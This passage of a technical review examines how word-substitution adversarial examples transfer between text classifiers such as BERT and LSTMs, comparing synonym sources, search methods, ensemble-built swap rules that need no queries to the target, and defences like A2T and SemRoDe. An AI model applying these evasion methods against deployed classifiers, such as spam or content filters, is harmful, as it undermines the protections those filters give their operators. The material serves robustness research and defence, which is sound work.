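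Pre-training probably explains much of this. A model with random starting vectors learns about each word only from the news stories in its training set, so it may handle any synonym that is rare there badly. GloVe vectors already contain some information about such words, and many swaps that fool the random-vector model fail on the GloVe model. A swap that fools a GloVe model has to exploit some other weakness, which the random-vector model may well have too.

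Yuan and colleagues suggest another reason why BERT resists transferred examples. They measured how much each word in the headline "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update" mattered to each model. Most models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while the BERT family relied on more of the words, so changing a few had less effect.

They also replaced "Storage" with each of eight WordNet candidates and measured how far the log probability of the correct label fell. "Depot" caused the largest fall, 6.38 in one word-based model. In the three BERT-type models, no candidate caused a fall of more than 0.02.

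Five of the other candidates, "entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition", "warehousing" and "repositing", had identical effects to two decimal places within each word-based model. In one model, each lowered the log-probability of the correct label by 4.14, making that label about 63 times less likely. This is unlikely to be chance. The models almost certainly lacked all five words in their vocabularies and replaced each with the same "unknown word" symbol, so the attack in effect deleted the word "Storage", much as a misspelling would. BERT can split "storehouse" into familiar pieces, so it gets more information from the same swap. This would help explain why tokenisation matters so much.

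It also gives a reason to expect the synonym source to affect transfer. The defence paper *SemRoDe* (2024) counts 147,306 entries in WordNet, 65,713 words in the counter-fitted vectors and 30,522 in the vocabulary of the contextual source. A source with a small vocabulary of common words and word pieces should offer fewer replacements that a word-based target doesn't know. Yuan and colleagues used only WordNet, so they didn't test this.

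The paper's summary states that examples made against BERT transfer slightly worse than others, but the table only partly supports this. BERT examples fool word-based models less often than examples from other word-based models do, but they fool character-based and ELMo models more often than examples from GloVe models do. BERT examples are less specialised, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the target is.

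### Attacking several models at once

An attacker can also make examples that fool several surrogates at once. Yuan and colleagues average the output scores of a small group of models, called an ensemble, and attack the average. A swap that exploits a quirk of one model changes the average only slightly, so the search tends to favour swaps that affect most of the models.

To pick the members, they used a genetic algorithm, this time on groups of models instead of altered texts. For each target, the algorithm takes each member's transfer rate under whichever of the two attacks works less well, and keeps the highest of these rates. The group's score is the average over all targets. Suppose one member's examples fool a target 40% of the time with PWWS and 30% with the genetic attack, and another member's do so 35% and 34% of the time. The second member is the better one for that target, because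 its lower rate is 34% and the first member's is 30%.

For AG News and PWWS, the algorithm chose a group of four that contained RoBERTa, an LSTM with ELMo, a BiLSTM with GloVe and a CNN with fastText. These models differ in tokenisation, architecture and word vectors, which fits the ranking of factors. Adversarial examples made against the algorithm's groups usually transferred better than those made against groups chosen by a senior researcher. Some ensembles beat the average base transfer rate, so attacking them worked better than attacking a second copy of the target typically would. Beyond six members, each extra model improved transfer less.

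The researchers then turned the ensemble attack into a list of word-replacement rules. They tried every WordNet replacement for every word in the training texts and recorded how much it lowered the ensemble's score for the correct label and raised its scores for the other labels. They ranked the rules by the average of these changes over all the texts. To alter a new text, the attacker applies the highest-ranked rule that fits, then the next, until 30% of the words have changed. The attacker needs to know the text's correct label but never has to query the target model.

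These are the success rates of the rules, compared with attacks that query each target directly:

| Dataset and target | Rules, no queries | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| AG News, BERT | 33.0% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| MR, all 63 models | 87.7% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| MR, BERT | 58.3% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On AG News, the rules did as well as PWWS, which needed an average of 176 queries per text. The genetic attack did better but needed 381 queries. Against BERT on MR, the rules were 20 points behind PWWS.

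Yuan and colleagues print three altered AG News stories that fooled all 63 models, although the table shows that the rules don't fool every model on every text. In one story, the House votes to "contract" the space agency's budget instead of cutting it. In another, "President Bush" becomes "Chairman Bush". In the third, "Nortel Networks Corp." becomes "Nortel Web Corp.", which is no longer the company's name. A reader would still recognise each story's topic, so the original labels remain correct, but several of the swaps use the wrong sense of the word.

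The ensemble's six members are among the 63 targets, so these tests aren't entirely on unseen models. To test only on unseen models, the researchers repeated the procedure on SNLI and applied the rules to three models that had played no part in finding them. The rules' success rates were 72.4% against ESIM, 73.8% against DecompAtt and 68.4% against XLNet. TextFooler, which queried each model about 24 times per text, reached 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7%. Rules built from WordNet thus nearly matched an attack that used counter-fitted vectors and could query the target.

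### Why do different models make the same mistakes?

Many of the rules reflect coincidences in the training data. In the MR reviews, "brainy" was associated with negative reviews, so replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" pushes a model towards the negative label. For negative reviews, the rules that push a model towards the positive label include changing "bizarre" to "outlandish" and "toilet" to "bathroom".

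Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, argue that such coincidences are unavoidable when the vocabulary is large and the dataset limited. If half of all reviews are positive, a word that has no connection with sentiment and appears in three training reviews has a 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% chance of appearing only in reviews with the same label. Among 4,000 such words, about 1,000 would seem to predict the label perfectly. Models trained on the same reviews are exposed to the same false clues, whatever their architecture, so an attack that finds them on one model can use them on another.

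Yuan and colleagues' results support this explanation. They also built rules based only on how strongly each word is associated with each label, without using a classifier. On MR, these rules fooled the 63 models 79.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the rules from the ensemble. The gap was wider on AG News (39.6% against 69.0%), so associations between single words and labels can't explain all of the transfer.

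Some of these associations are not coincidences. One of the rules for positive MR reviews changes "average" to "mediocre", which is a harsher word, so a model that then scores the review as less positive has learned a real difference in meaning.

Kuleshov and colleagues found fairly weak transfer. Their attack uses a language model, and it uses counter-fitted vectors to judge whether a new text is close enough in meaning to the original. On Yelp, it cut an LSTM's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%. The same altered texts cut a word-based CNN's accuracy from 94.2% to 85.2% and a character-based CNN's from 94.9% to 91.0%. These figures include texts on which the attack on the LSTM had failed. If the failures had no effect on the word-based CNN, about 15% of the successful examples transferred to it (9.0/61.5). Yuan and colleagues counted only successful examples, so their higher transfer rates aren't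 directly comparable.

### Does the attacker's synonym source matter?

Zang and colleagues compared transfer for three sources. The table shows how often the target still classified the altered texts correctly, so lower figures mean better transfer:

| Direction | Source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM to BERT | Vectors with language-model filter | 81.93% | 70.61% | 61.26% |
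| BiLSTM to BERT | WordNet | 77.29% | 64.94% | 65.34% |
| BiLSTM to BERT | HowNet | 75.80% | 64.71% | 59.54% |
| BERT to BiLSTM | Vectors with language-model filter | 86.63% | 65.71% | 49.66% |
| BERT to BiLSTM | WordNet | 81.64% | 58.67% | 45.16% |
| BERT to BiLSTM | HowNet | 78.42% | 58.11% | 46.89% |

HowNet did best in five of the six comparisons, but its lead over WordNet was mostly small. Each figure is based on at most 1,000 examples, so a gap of less than about four points could plausibly be due to chance. HowNet and WordNet differed by more than that only once, in transfer from BiLSTM to BERT on SNLI. The vectors did worse than WordNet by about 5 to 7 points on IMDB and SST-2. On SNLI they did better than WordNet in one direction of transfer and worse in the other.

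Besides their synonym sources, the attacks differed in search method and in how many words they changed. The vector attack used a genetic algorithm, the WordNet attack a greedy search and the HowNet attack particle swarm optimisation. Against the BiLSTM on IMDB reviews, the vector attack changed 9.8% of the words, the WordNet attack 6.5% and the HowNet attack 3.7%.

On IMDB, examples with more changes transferred less well, even though each change gives the second model another chance to go wrong. A genetic algorithm changes words partly at random, and some of its swaps may stay in the text without doing much to fool any model. The vector attack's poor transfer may therefore come from its search method as much as from its synonyms.

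The examples also came from different sets of reviews. The HowNet attack fooled the BiLSTM on all 1,000 IMDB reviews, while the other two each failed on about 130. The transfer results for those two therefore leave out the reviews that were harder to attack, and BERT may also be easier to fool on the ones that remain. HowNet's examples transferred best without this advantage, so the table may understate how well they transfer.

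Zang and colleagues excluded replacements that weren't in the vocabulary, which rules out unknown words as one possible cause of their BiLSTM's failures.

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) compares particle swarm optimisation with a local search, which improves a text by small changes, using HowNet as the synonym source for both. The local search transferred better in all six comparisons, by about 2 to 5 percentage points. For example, when BERT was tested on IMDB examples made for a BiLSTM, its accuracy was 80.70% with the swarm and 77.48% with the local search, where lower accuracy means better transfer. These differences between search methods are larger than most of the gaps between HowNet and WordNet in the table.

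The experiment also repeats Zang and colleagues' HowNet attack, apparently with the same search and in the same settings. Its accuracies are about 2 to 5 points higher than theirs in every case. In the IMDB example, the accuracy is 80.70%, compared with their 75.80%. If two runs of one attack can differ this much, a ranking that depends on smaller gaps isn't reliable.

### The same source with different searches

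TextFooler and a later attack allow a similar comparison for counter-fitted vectors. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, designed an attack for targets that return only a label, with no confidence score. It shares TextFooler's synonym source and part-of-speech filter, but works in three stages:

1. Choose up to 30% of the words and replace them one by one with random candidates until the label changes.
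2. Put the original words back, starting with those that restore the most similarity to the original text, for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. Use a genetic algorithm to find replacements that make the text still more similar to the original without correcting the label.

The two attacks produced these results on IMDB, again as the accuracy of the target:

| Surrogate | Target | TextFooler | Label-only attack |
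|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | LSTM | 84.9% | 79.1% |
| CNN | BERT | 90.2% | 84.6% |
| LSTM | CNN | 74.9% | 73.6% |
| LSTM | BERT | 87.9% | 80.8% |
| BERT | CNN | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| BERT | LSTM | 85.1% | 86.9% |

BERT classified about 91% of the unaltered reviews correctly, so TextFooler's examples from the CNN had almost no effect on it. The label-only attack transferred better in four of the six cases, by up to 7 points. Both attacks use the same synonym source, yet the differences between them are about as large as those between the sources that Zang and colleagues compared on IMDB.

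Maheshwary and colleagues conclude that their examples transfer better than those of earlier attacks, but TextFooler's transferred slightly better when BERT was the surrogate. Their attack also changed fewer words, averaging 3.1% against BERT on IMDB, compared with 6.1% for TextFooler. So an example with fewer swaps doesn't necessarily transfer less well. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since TextFooler rejects texts below a fixed similarity, while their label-only attack tries to maximise similarity.

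### When transfer means that the correct answer has changed

Examples seem to transfer much better on SNLI than on film reviews. TextFooler's examples against ESIM, a model built for sentence pairs, reduced BERT's accuracy to 59.3%, from 89.4% on unaltered pairs. Li and colleagues report that BERT-Attack's examples also transferred better on sentence pairs than in text classification.

SNLI's short sentences may be part of the reason, but some swaps, such as "kid" to "girl", also change the correct answer. The attack counts as a success whenever the surrogate changes its answer, even when the new answer is correct. Every other competent model should change its answer too, so the example will transfer very well.

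A high transfer rate can therefore be a sign of bad replacements, and the synonym source that preserves meaning least well could have the highest rate. None of the transfer tables above separates examples whose original label is still correct after the substitution from those whose label is now wrong.

This problem may affect *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani et al., 2024). The study took 50 candidates per word from AraBERT, a masked language model for Arabic, and kept those with a suitable part of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.80. The targets were a CNN, an LSTM and another version of AraBERT, trained on hotel reviews and on social media posts in dialect.

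Alshahrani and colleagues tested 245 examples from each dataset and measured transfer as the drop in a target model's accuracy from the original texts to the altered ones. On the hotel reviews, examples made against the CNN lowered BERT's accuracy by 51 points and the LSTM's by 13. On the social media posts, the drops were 79 and 67 points. BERT was the most affected target on both datasets. They write that TextFooler's results in English were similar, but in those results BERT kept a higher accuracy than the older models whenever both were tested on the same examples.

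The published examples suggest a reason. The hotel reviews have four possible labels, including "good" and "excellent". In one review labelled "good", the attack replaced the word "good" with "excellent", and the model changed its label to "excellent", which was arguably correct. In a social media post, "May God have mercy on Nadine" became "May God protect Nadine", which turns a condolence into a good wish. BERT was the most accurate of the three models on unaltered texts, so if many of the swaps changed the meaning like this, it would also be the most likely to change its answer to match.

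The figures are also questionable because, in every comparison, the accuracy on the original texts and the accuracy on the altered texts add up to 100%, apart from rounding. For the CNN's examples given to BERT, they are 75.51% and 24.48%, which correspond to 185 and 60 of the 245 texts. Two separate measurements wouldn't add up to 100% every time. Both numbers probably describe a single division of the texts into two groups, so they are weak evidence of how far accuracy fell.

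### What would isolate the source?

A fair test of how the synonym source affects transfer would need to keep the search, filters, number of candidates, surrogate and target the same throughout. It would also need to compare examples made from the same texts with similar numbers of changed words, and have people check that the correct label had not changed. None of the experiments described above does all of this.

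*Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (2021) comes closest to answering this question. It studies author profiling, in which a program infers personal information about writers from their style, and tests attacks that change words to prevent this. The attacker has no access to the profiling model or its training data, so every successful example depends on transfer from a surrogate model. When the surrogate was trained on roughly labelled text, the best attacks pushed the profiling model's performance below chance.

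The attack ranks words the same way each time but takes replacements from three sources: counter-fitted vectors, BERT with the original word hidden, and BERT with the original word partly obscured, which is a compromise between the methods of BAE and BERT-Attack. The sources differed in how well their examples transferred when no filters were applied, but the gap nearly disappeared with filters.

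Filters had a similar effect on the attack success rates of different sources. This comparison is also uncertain, because the sources had different limits on the number of candidates and the attacks changed different numbers of words. *SemRoDe* found that the sources share much of their vocabulary (about 96% of the counter-fitted words also have a GloVe vector) but usually offer different replacements for the same word. The small gap under filtering therefore doesn't show that the sources are interchangeable, since different swaps can fool a second model about equally often.

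## Does adversarial training with one source protect against attacks that use another?

Adversarial training with one synonym source usually gives some protection against attacks that use another, but in most experiments much less than against the attack that supplied the training examples. One defence from 2024, however, protected a model about equally well whichever of four sources it trained with.

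Most early papers on word-substitution attacks tested adversarial training only against the attack that had produced the training examples. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed an attack fast enough to use throughout training and then tested the trained models against several other attacks.

### How A2T works

Their method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), uses counter-fitted vectors. It trains a classifier in epochs, which are passes through the training data:

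1. Train for one epoch on ordinary texts.
2. Shuffle the texts and attack the current model until there are enough adversarial examples to equal 20% of the training set. Skip texts on which the attack fails.
3. Train for an epoch on the ordinary texts and the adversarial examples together, giving each altered text the label of its original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, with new examples each time.

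The new examples matter because the model changes as it trains, and swaps that fooled it an epoch ago may no longer do so.

Within step 2, the attack first ranks the words of a text. Instead of deleting them one at a time, as TextFooler does, it computes the gradient of the model's loss L, a measure of how wrong its prediction is, with respect to the vector eᵢ of each word:

importance of word i = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖₁

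The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. A large sum means that a small change to the word's vector would change the loss a lot. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the values for all the words. The defender can compute them because it has full access to its own model.

Like TextFooler, the attack then goes down the ranking and keeps the most damaging swap for each word. It takes the word's 20 nearest counter-fitted neighbours and rejects those with a different part of speech or a cosine similarity below 0.8. It also rejects a new text if DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, rates its similarity to the original below 0.9. It may change at most 10% of the words and make at most 200 queries during training. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler.

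### The same attack with a different source

A variant called A2T-MLM takes its 20 candidates from BERT instead. Yoo and Qi trained models with each version and attacked them with both, raising the limit to 2,000 queries per text. The table gives the attack success rates against BERT after ordinary training, after training with counter-fitted swaps and after training with BERT's swaps, in that order:

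| Source of the attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 42.9 / 12.7 / 34.5% | 20.9 / 13.2 / 18.9% | 25.4 / 11.5 / 21.0% | 53.3 / 15.6 / 47.2% |
| BERT | 76.6 / 61.7 / 48.3% | 37.7 / 33.2 / 24.7% | 47.1 / 42.5 / 27.9% | 77.9 / 76.7 / 37.1% |

Adversarial training with either source lowered the success rate of both attacks on all four datasets. The rate fell by 8 to 41 percentage points when training and attack used the same source, and by 1 to 15 points when they used different ones. The difference was clearest on SNLI, where training with counter-fitted swaps cut the success rate of the counter-fitted attack from 53.3% to 15.6%, but that of the BERT-based attack only from 77.9% to 76.7%.

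The two attacks differ mainly in their synonym source, but A2T-MLM also lacks the word-similarity filter. Part of the gap between them could come from the less similar words that BERT suggests and the filter would have removed.

The modest protection across sources may have little to do with synonyms. For comparison, Yoo and Qi trained models on about the same number of extra texts from two methods that aren't attacks. SSMBA blanks out parts of a text and has a language model fill them in, while back-translation translates a text into German and back. On IMDB, SSMBA lowered the counter-fitted attack's success rate to 29.5%, compared with 34.5% for training on BERT's adversarial swaps. It lowered the BERT-based attack's success rate to 59.6%, compared with 61.7% for counter-fitted training. On the other three datasets, adversarial training with the source the attack didn't use beat the better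 of the two methods by at most 3 percentage points.

The RoBERTa results are better evidence that training on one source really protects against attacks that use another, at least in one direction. On SNLI, training on BERT's swaps lowered the counter-fitted attack's success rate from 48.4% to 40.3%, while the other two methods did not lower it.

### A shared source is not enough

Yoo and Qi also ran four published attacks against the same models. The table again gives success rates against BERT after ordinary training, counter-fitted training and BERT-based training:

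| Attack | Source | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.0 / 66.0 / 88.2% | 91.6 / 90.6 / 89.0% | 55.9 / 57.9 / 67.7% | 97.5 / 92.2 / 94.1% |
| BAE | BERT, word hidden | 60.5 / 46.7 / 52.4% | 52.6 / 51.5 / 43.8% | 37.8 / 34.4 / 31.3% | 76.7 / 75.9 / 60.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 87.5 / 70.9 / 87.1% | 82.1 / 80.4 / 81.3% | 67.9 / 65.4 / 72.2% | 98.5 / 97.5 / 97.5% |
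| Particle swarm | HowNet | 43.8 / 16.5 / 29.9% | 81.6 / 73.2 / 75.4% | 40.3 / 26.4 / 34.4% | 92.1 / 89.1 / 89.7% |

TextFooler takes its candidates from the same counter-fitted vectors as A2T, but after A2T training its success rate on MR fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%, and on Yelp it rose by two points.

TextFooler's filters are much looser than A2T's. It considers 50 neighbours per word instead of 20, accepts a cosine similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and has no limit on how many words it changes. A2T can replace two words in a 20-word MR sentence. A model that has learned to withstand two close synonyms may still fail when TextFooler replaces six words with more distant ones. Singh and colleagues also found A2T to be a fairly mild attack. In one of their tests, it lowered a CNN's accuracy from 76.8% to 44.3%, while BAE lowered it to 27.6% and their own GloVe-based attack to 5.8%.

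The published attacks also had a larger query budget, 5,000 per text. That difference can't explain the result on MR, where TextFooler needs at most about 20 + 20 × 50 = 1,020 queries for a typical sentence. But it could need nearly 11,000 for a 215-word IMDB review, so the limit will sometimes stop the attack. A model slightly harder to fool makes the search longer, so more attacks run out of queries. This may be one reason A2T training looks more effective on IMDB than on MR.

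The query limit probably matters even more for the particle-swarm attack with HowNet, since swarm searches often need tens of thousands of queries on long texts. The attack's success rate fell by 27 points on IMDB and 14 on Yelp, but by only 8 on MR and 3 on SNLI, where texts are short. The large falls are therefore weak evidence that counter-fitted training protects against HowNet's words in particular. The success rate of PWWS, which uses WordNet and a search that needs fewer queries, fell by 17 points on IMDB and by 1 to 3 on the other datasets.

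Matching the attack's source still helped against BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT. Across the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, BERT-based training lowered BAE's success rate more than counter-fitted training did in seven of eight cases. Against TextFooler, which uses counter-fitted vectors, counter-fitted training did better in only four of eight. In one of the other four, RoBERTa on IMDB, TextFooler succeeded on 82.4% of texts after counter-fitted training and 72.9% after BERT-based training.

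### Old examples and new attacks

A defence looks much stronger against adversarial examples that someone made before it existed. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) distinguishes static evaluation, which replays examples made against an undefended model, from dynamic evaluation, which attacks the defended model afresh. Yoo and Qi did both. They collected 1,000 examples per attack that had fooled the ordinary BERT and gave them to the BERT trained with A2T. These are the results on IMDB:

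| Attack | Old examples classified correctly | Success rate of a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| A2T | 94.6% | 12.7% |
| TextFooler | 94.0% | 66.0% |
| PWWS | 89.1% | 70.9% |
| Particle swarm with HowNet | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| BAE | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| A2T-MLM | 75.9% | 61.7% |

The adversarially trained model classified 89.1% of the old PWWS examples correctly, but a new PWWS attack on it still succeeded on 70.9% of texts. The first figure overstates the model's protection against WordNet swaps because the old examples exploited weaknesses of the ordinary model.

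Replaying old examples tests whether they transfer from the old model to the new one. A second BERT with ordinary training and a different random start would also classify some of them correctly. Yoo and Qi don't report how many, so it isn't clear how much of the 89.1% is due to adversarial training.

On SNLI, replaying old adversarial examples revealed more errors than running a new attack. The trained model still misclassified 43.6% of the old A2T examples. The original attack had succeeded on 53.3% of texts, so roughly 23% of texts should still have an adversarial version within A2T's limits. A new A2T attack found one for only 15.6%. Some of the difference may come from sentences that the trained model gets wrong even without changes, but the greedy search probably also missed versions that would have worked. Using both tests therefore gives a better estimate of robustness than either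 alone.

*Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) tests a defence that reverses swaps instead of retraining the classifier. The researchers ran a modified TextFooler on film reviews and recorded which swaps changed a BERT classifier's label. When one of the recorded replacement words appears in a new text, the defence puts the original word back and takes a majority vote over several restored versions. This reportedly reduced attack success by 90.5% for TextFooler and 74.0% for PWWS. The researchers expected the defence to do well against TextFooler because it uses the same dictionary as that attack. However, the test replayed the attacks, so they could not adapt to the defence, for example by avoiding the recorded swaps.

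Their comparison with two defences that train in vector space is also doubtful. They list eight reductions for these defences on IMDB, and six of the figures match, to the first decimal place, attack success rates that *SemRoDe* gives for MR.

### Why BERT's swaps cost accuracy

The source of the training examples also affected how well the models of Yoo and Qi classified ordinary texts. These are the accuracies of BERT without any attack:

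| Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.97% | 85.40% | 96.34% | 90.29% |
| Counter-fitted swaps (A2T) | 94.49% | 85.61% | 96.68% | 90.16% |
| BERT's swaps (A2T-MLM) | 93.05% | 83.80% | 95.85% | 87.87% |

Adversarial training with counter-fitted synonyms left accuracy about the same or slightly higher, while BERT-based training lowered it on every dataset, by up to 2.4 points. The difference was larger when a model was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. A model trained on Yelp reviews and tested on IMDB scored 88.3% after ordinary training, 89.2% after counter-fitted training and 85.0% after BERT-based training.

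Yoo and Qi blame BERT's tendency to propose words that change the meaning. If BERT replaces "good" with "bad" in a positive review, adversarial training still labels the new text positive, so the classifier learns from a wrong label. They didn't have people check the examples, but BAE's poor human ratings support this explanation. The lack of a word-similarity filter could also have contributed, since it would have removed most antonyms from BERT's candidates.

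The same explanation casts doubt on the protection itself. Every changed answer counts as a successful attack, so a classifier that has learned to ignore changes of meaning will look robust. This fits the results on SNLI, where BERT-based training produced both its largest fall in attack success, from 77.9% to 37.1%, and its largest loss of ordinary accuracy. Changes of meaning might also explain why counter-fitted training did almost nothing against the BERT-based attack on SNLI. If many of that attack's successes changed the correct answer, a good classifier should change its answer too. Only human labels for those examples could show how many did.

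Yoo and Qi found that RoBERTa was more vulnerable than BERT to the BERT-based attack on IMDB (81.5% against 76.6%) but less vulnerable to the one using counter-fitted vectors (34.3% against 42.9%). They suggest that RoBERTa, as the better model, more often changes its prediction when a swap really has changed the correct label.

### Do hand-checked examples help?

The retraining experiment by Zang and colleagues on SST-2 supports the idea that invalid examples weaken adversarial training. Besides the 692 WordNet examples, they retrained the BiLSTM with the same number from the vector-based attack and from the HowNet attack. They also picked out 692 examples from the HowNet attack that people had confirmed as valid, and trained with those. The table gives the change in each attack's success rate, in percentage points:

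| Source of the attack | Success before | Trained with vectors | Trained with WordNet | Trained with HowNet | HowNet, hand-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors with language-model filter | 67.70% | −2.60 | −0.60 | −3.53 | −5.10 |
| WordNet | 73.30% | −2.67 | −3.50 | −3.13 | −3.53 |
| HowNet | 93.80% | −1.07 | +0.03 | −2.93 | −4.33 |

Training on WordNet examples did not protect against the HowNet attack. Training on HowNet examples protected against all three attacks, and it reduced the vector-based attack's success more than training on that attack's own examples did. HowNet offers several times as many candidates per word, so its examples may have covered more of the swaps that the other attacks use.

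Checking the examples by hand improved the result in every row. Going by the human ratings of this attack, perhaps 200 of the 692 unchecked examples had a wrong or doubtful label.

All of these effects are small. Even after training with hand-checked examples, the HowNet attack succeeded on about 89% of texts, and a difference of about a point between two cells could be due to chance. Zang and colleagues also used few adversarial examples. They generated 692, equal to 10% of SST-2's training texts, and did so only once, whereas A2T used about 4,000 new examples on IMDB before each of three epochs. But more examples don't always help. When Yoo and Qi varied the number of adversarial examples on IMDB from zero to the size of the whole training set, 20% of that size gave the most robust model.

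The three attacks in the table differ in search method as well as source, so the grid doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

### A defence that works with any of four sources

*SemRoDe* keeps the search and limits the same and varies only the source of the training substitutions. The attacks are PWWS (WordNet), BERT-Attack (BERT), TextFooler (counter-fitted vectors) and the word-replacement part of TextBugger (GloVe). Each allows up to 50 candidates per word, changes at most 30% of the words and keeps sentence similarity at 0.84 or higher.

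SemRoDe's defence doesn't directly train the classifier to label altered texts correctly. It adds a second term to the usual loss on ordinary texts:

L = L_base + λ · L_dist

The classifier turns each text into a vector, which its last layer uses to choose a label. L_dist measures the distance between the group of vectors from ordinary texts and the group from altered texts. The best-performing version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which transforms the vectors and compares the two groups' averages. Reducing L_dist makes the vectors of altered texts more like those of ordinary texts overall. Its weight, λ, was 1 in the main experiments.

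The table gives BERT's accuracy on MR under attack. Every model correctly classified 85% to 87% of the unaltered reviews.

| Training | WordNet attack | BERT attack | Counter-fitted attack | GloVe attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| TextFooler examples added to the data | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| A2T | 18.0% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| MMD with WordNet | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
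| MMD with BERT | 38.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 29.4% |
| MMD with counter-fitted vectors | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| MMD with GloVe | 37.4% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 28.8% |

The four MMD rows are nearly the same. Training with the matching source was not the best choice against any of the attacks, although the differences are too small to mean much with 500 test texts and one run per experiment. A2T and plain adversarial training gave no protection on MR, even against TextFooler, which agrees with Yoo and Qi's weak results on that dataset. With RoBERTa, adding TextFooler examples to the training data did help, most of all against TextFooler itself. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points under that attack, 6.4 under the WordNet one, 4.0 under the GloVe one and 2.8 under the BERT one.

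The MMD results for RoBERTa were similarly even, with one exception. The model trained with BERT's swaps scored 46.2% under the counter-fitted attack and 56.4% under the GloVe attack, while the other three scored about 55% under the counter-fitted attack and 43% under the GloVe attack. The two figures for the BERT-trained model may be in the wrong columns.

Exposure to the attacker's swaps during training can't explain the MMD-trained models' protection, because different sources rarely produce the same swaps. SemRoDe measures the overlap between two candidate sets as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. For example, two lists of 50 words that share two have an overlap of 2/98, or about 2%. The average overlap was 1.6% for WordNet and counter-fitted vectors, 2.0% for WordNet and BERT, and 3.6% for counter-fitted vectors and BERT. The highest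 average was 10.4%, for counter-fitted vectors and GloVe.

The defence might instead have learned what the attacks have in common. All four use the same greedy search. When the attacker switched to another search method, SemRoDe's accuracy dropped significantly, although it stayed above that of ordinary adversarial training. The defence also helped against an attack that inserts characters, raising BERT's accuracy from 48.0% to 58.8%. The added term doesn't use labels, which may also help because a swap that reverses the meaning of a review then doesn't directly train the classifier to give a wrong answer.

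The comparison with A2T is less reliable than the comparison between sources, because the MMD training froze the first 11 of BERT's 12 layers and the other methods did not. The frozen layers may account for some of the improvement.

Generating examples once at the start was enough for SemRoDe. New examples before each epoch, as in A2T, brought no significant gain.

### Training with several sources

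A defender who doesn't know the attacker's source can train with more than one. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, first tested single sources on five datasets, two for sentiment and three with sentence pairs. They trained on ordinary texts plus the examples of one attack, then tested on ready-made examples from another. The table shows the average accuracy on those examples, before and after adversarial training:

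| Trained with | Tested on | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (counter-fitted) | PWWS (WordNet) | 56.1 → 62.8% | 51.1 → 58.7% |
| TextFooler (counter-fitted) | Particle swarm (HowNet) | 50.3 → 60.2% | 51.3 → 54.8% |
| BAE (BERT) | PWWS (WordNet) | 56.1 → 61.2% | 51.1 → 51.9% |
| BAE (BERT) | Particle swarm (HowNet) | 50.3 → 59.7% | 51.3 → 52.5% |
| PWWS (WordNet) | TextFooler (counter-fitted) | 46.7 → 63.3% | 53.5 → 62.1% |
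| PWWS (WordNet) | BAE (BERT) | 45.4 → 62.7% | 45.8 → 53.3% |
| Particle swarm (HowNet) | TextFooler (counter-fitted) | 46.7 → 57.7% | 53.5 → 56.5% |
| Particle swarm (HowNet) | BAE (BERT) | 45.4 → 55.9% | 45.8 → 51.4% |

Accuracy rose in all 16 cases. TextFooler's examples gave more protection than BAE's against both targets, which fits Yoo and Qi's doubts about words from a masked language model. WordNet examples gave more protection than HowNet examples, the opposite of what Zang and colleagues found for attacks based on word vectors. Neither ranking is reliable, because the experiments used different models and differed in much more than the synonym source. Nguyen and Le's figures probably also overstate the protection, since a new attack on the retrained models would have found new weaknesses.

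Adding more attacks to the training data made the models more accurate against attacks left out of training but less accurate on ordinary texts. When trained with examples from one attack, RoBERTa correctly classified 60.4% of the adversarial examples from unfamiliar attacks and 89.9% of ordinary texts. With three attacks, it correctly classified 64.0% and 86.1%. BERT gained about 4 points on the adversarial examples and lost about 4 on ordinary texts.

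Nguyen and Le avoid most of this loss by training a separate adapter for each attack and another for ordinary texts. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. For each incoming text, their method blends the adapters, giving more weight to the adversarial ones when the model's predictions with the ordinary adapter are uncertain. With three known attacks, RoBERTa reached 69.1% on the unfamiliar examples and 91.6% on ordinary texts, compared with 91.7% on ordinary texts without adversarial training.

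Protection against an unseen attack may depend more on its similarity to the training attacks than on how many attacks the defender trains with. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a BERT spam filter was trained on a few attacks, including one that inserts characters. Against unseen attacks of the same broad class, it performed within 2.3 points of a filter trained on all of them. Protection was much weaker and less consistent against attacks that swap letters for lookalike symbols or change the order in which characters are stored.

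## What does a defence built on a list of synonyms guarantee?

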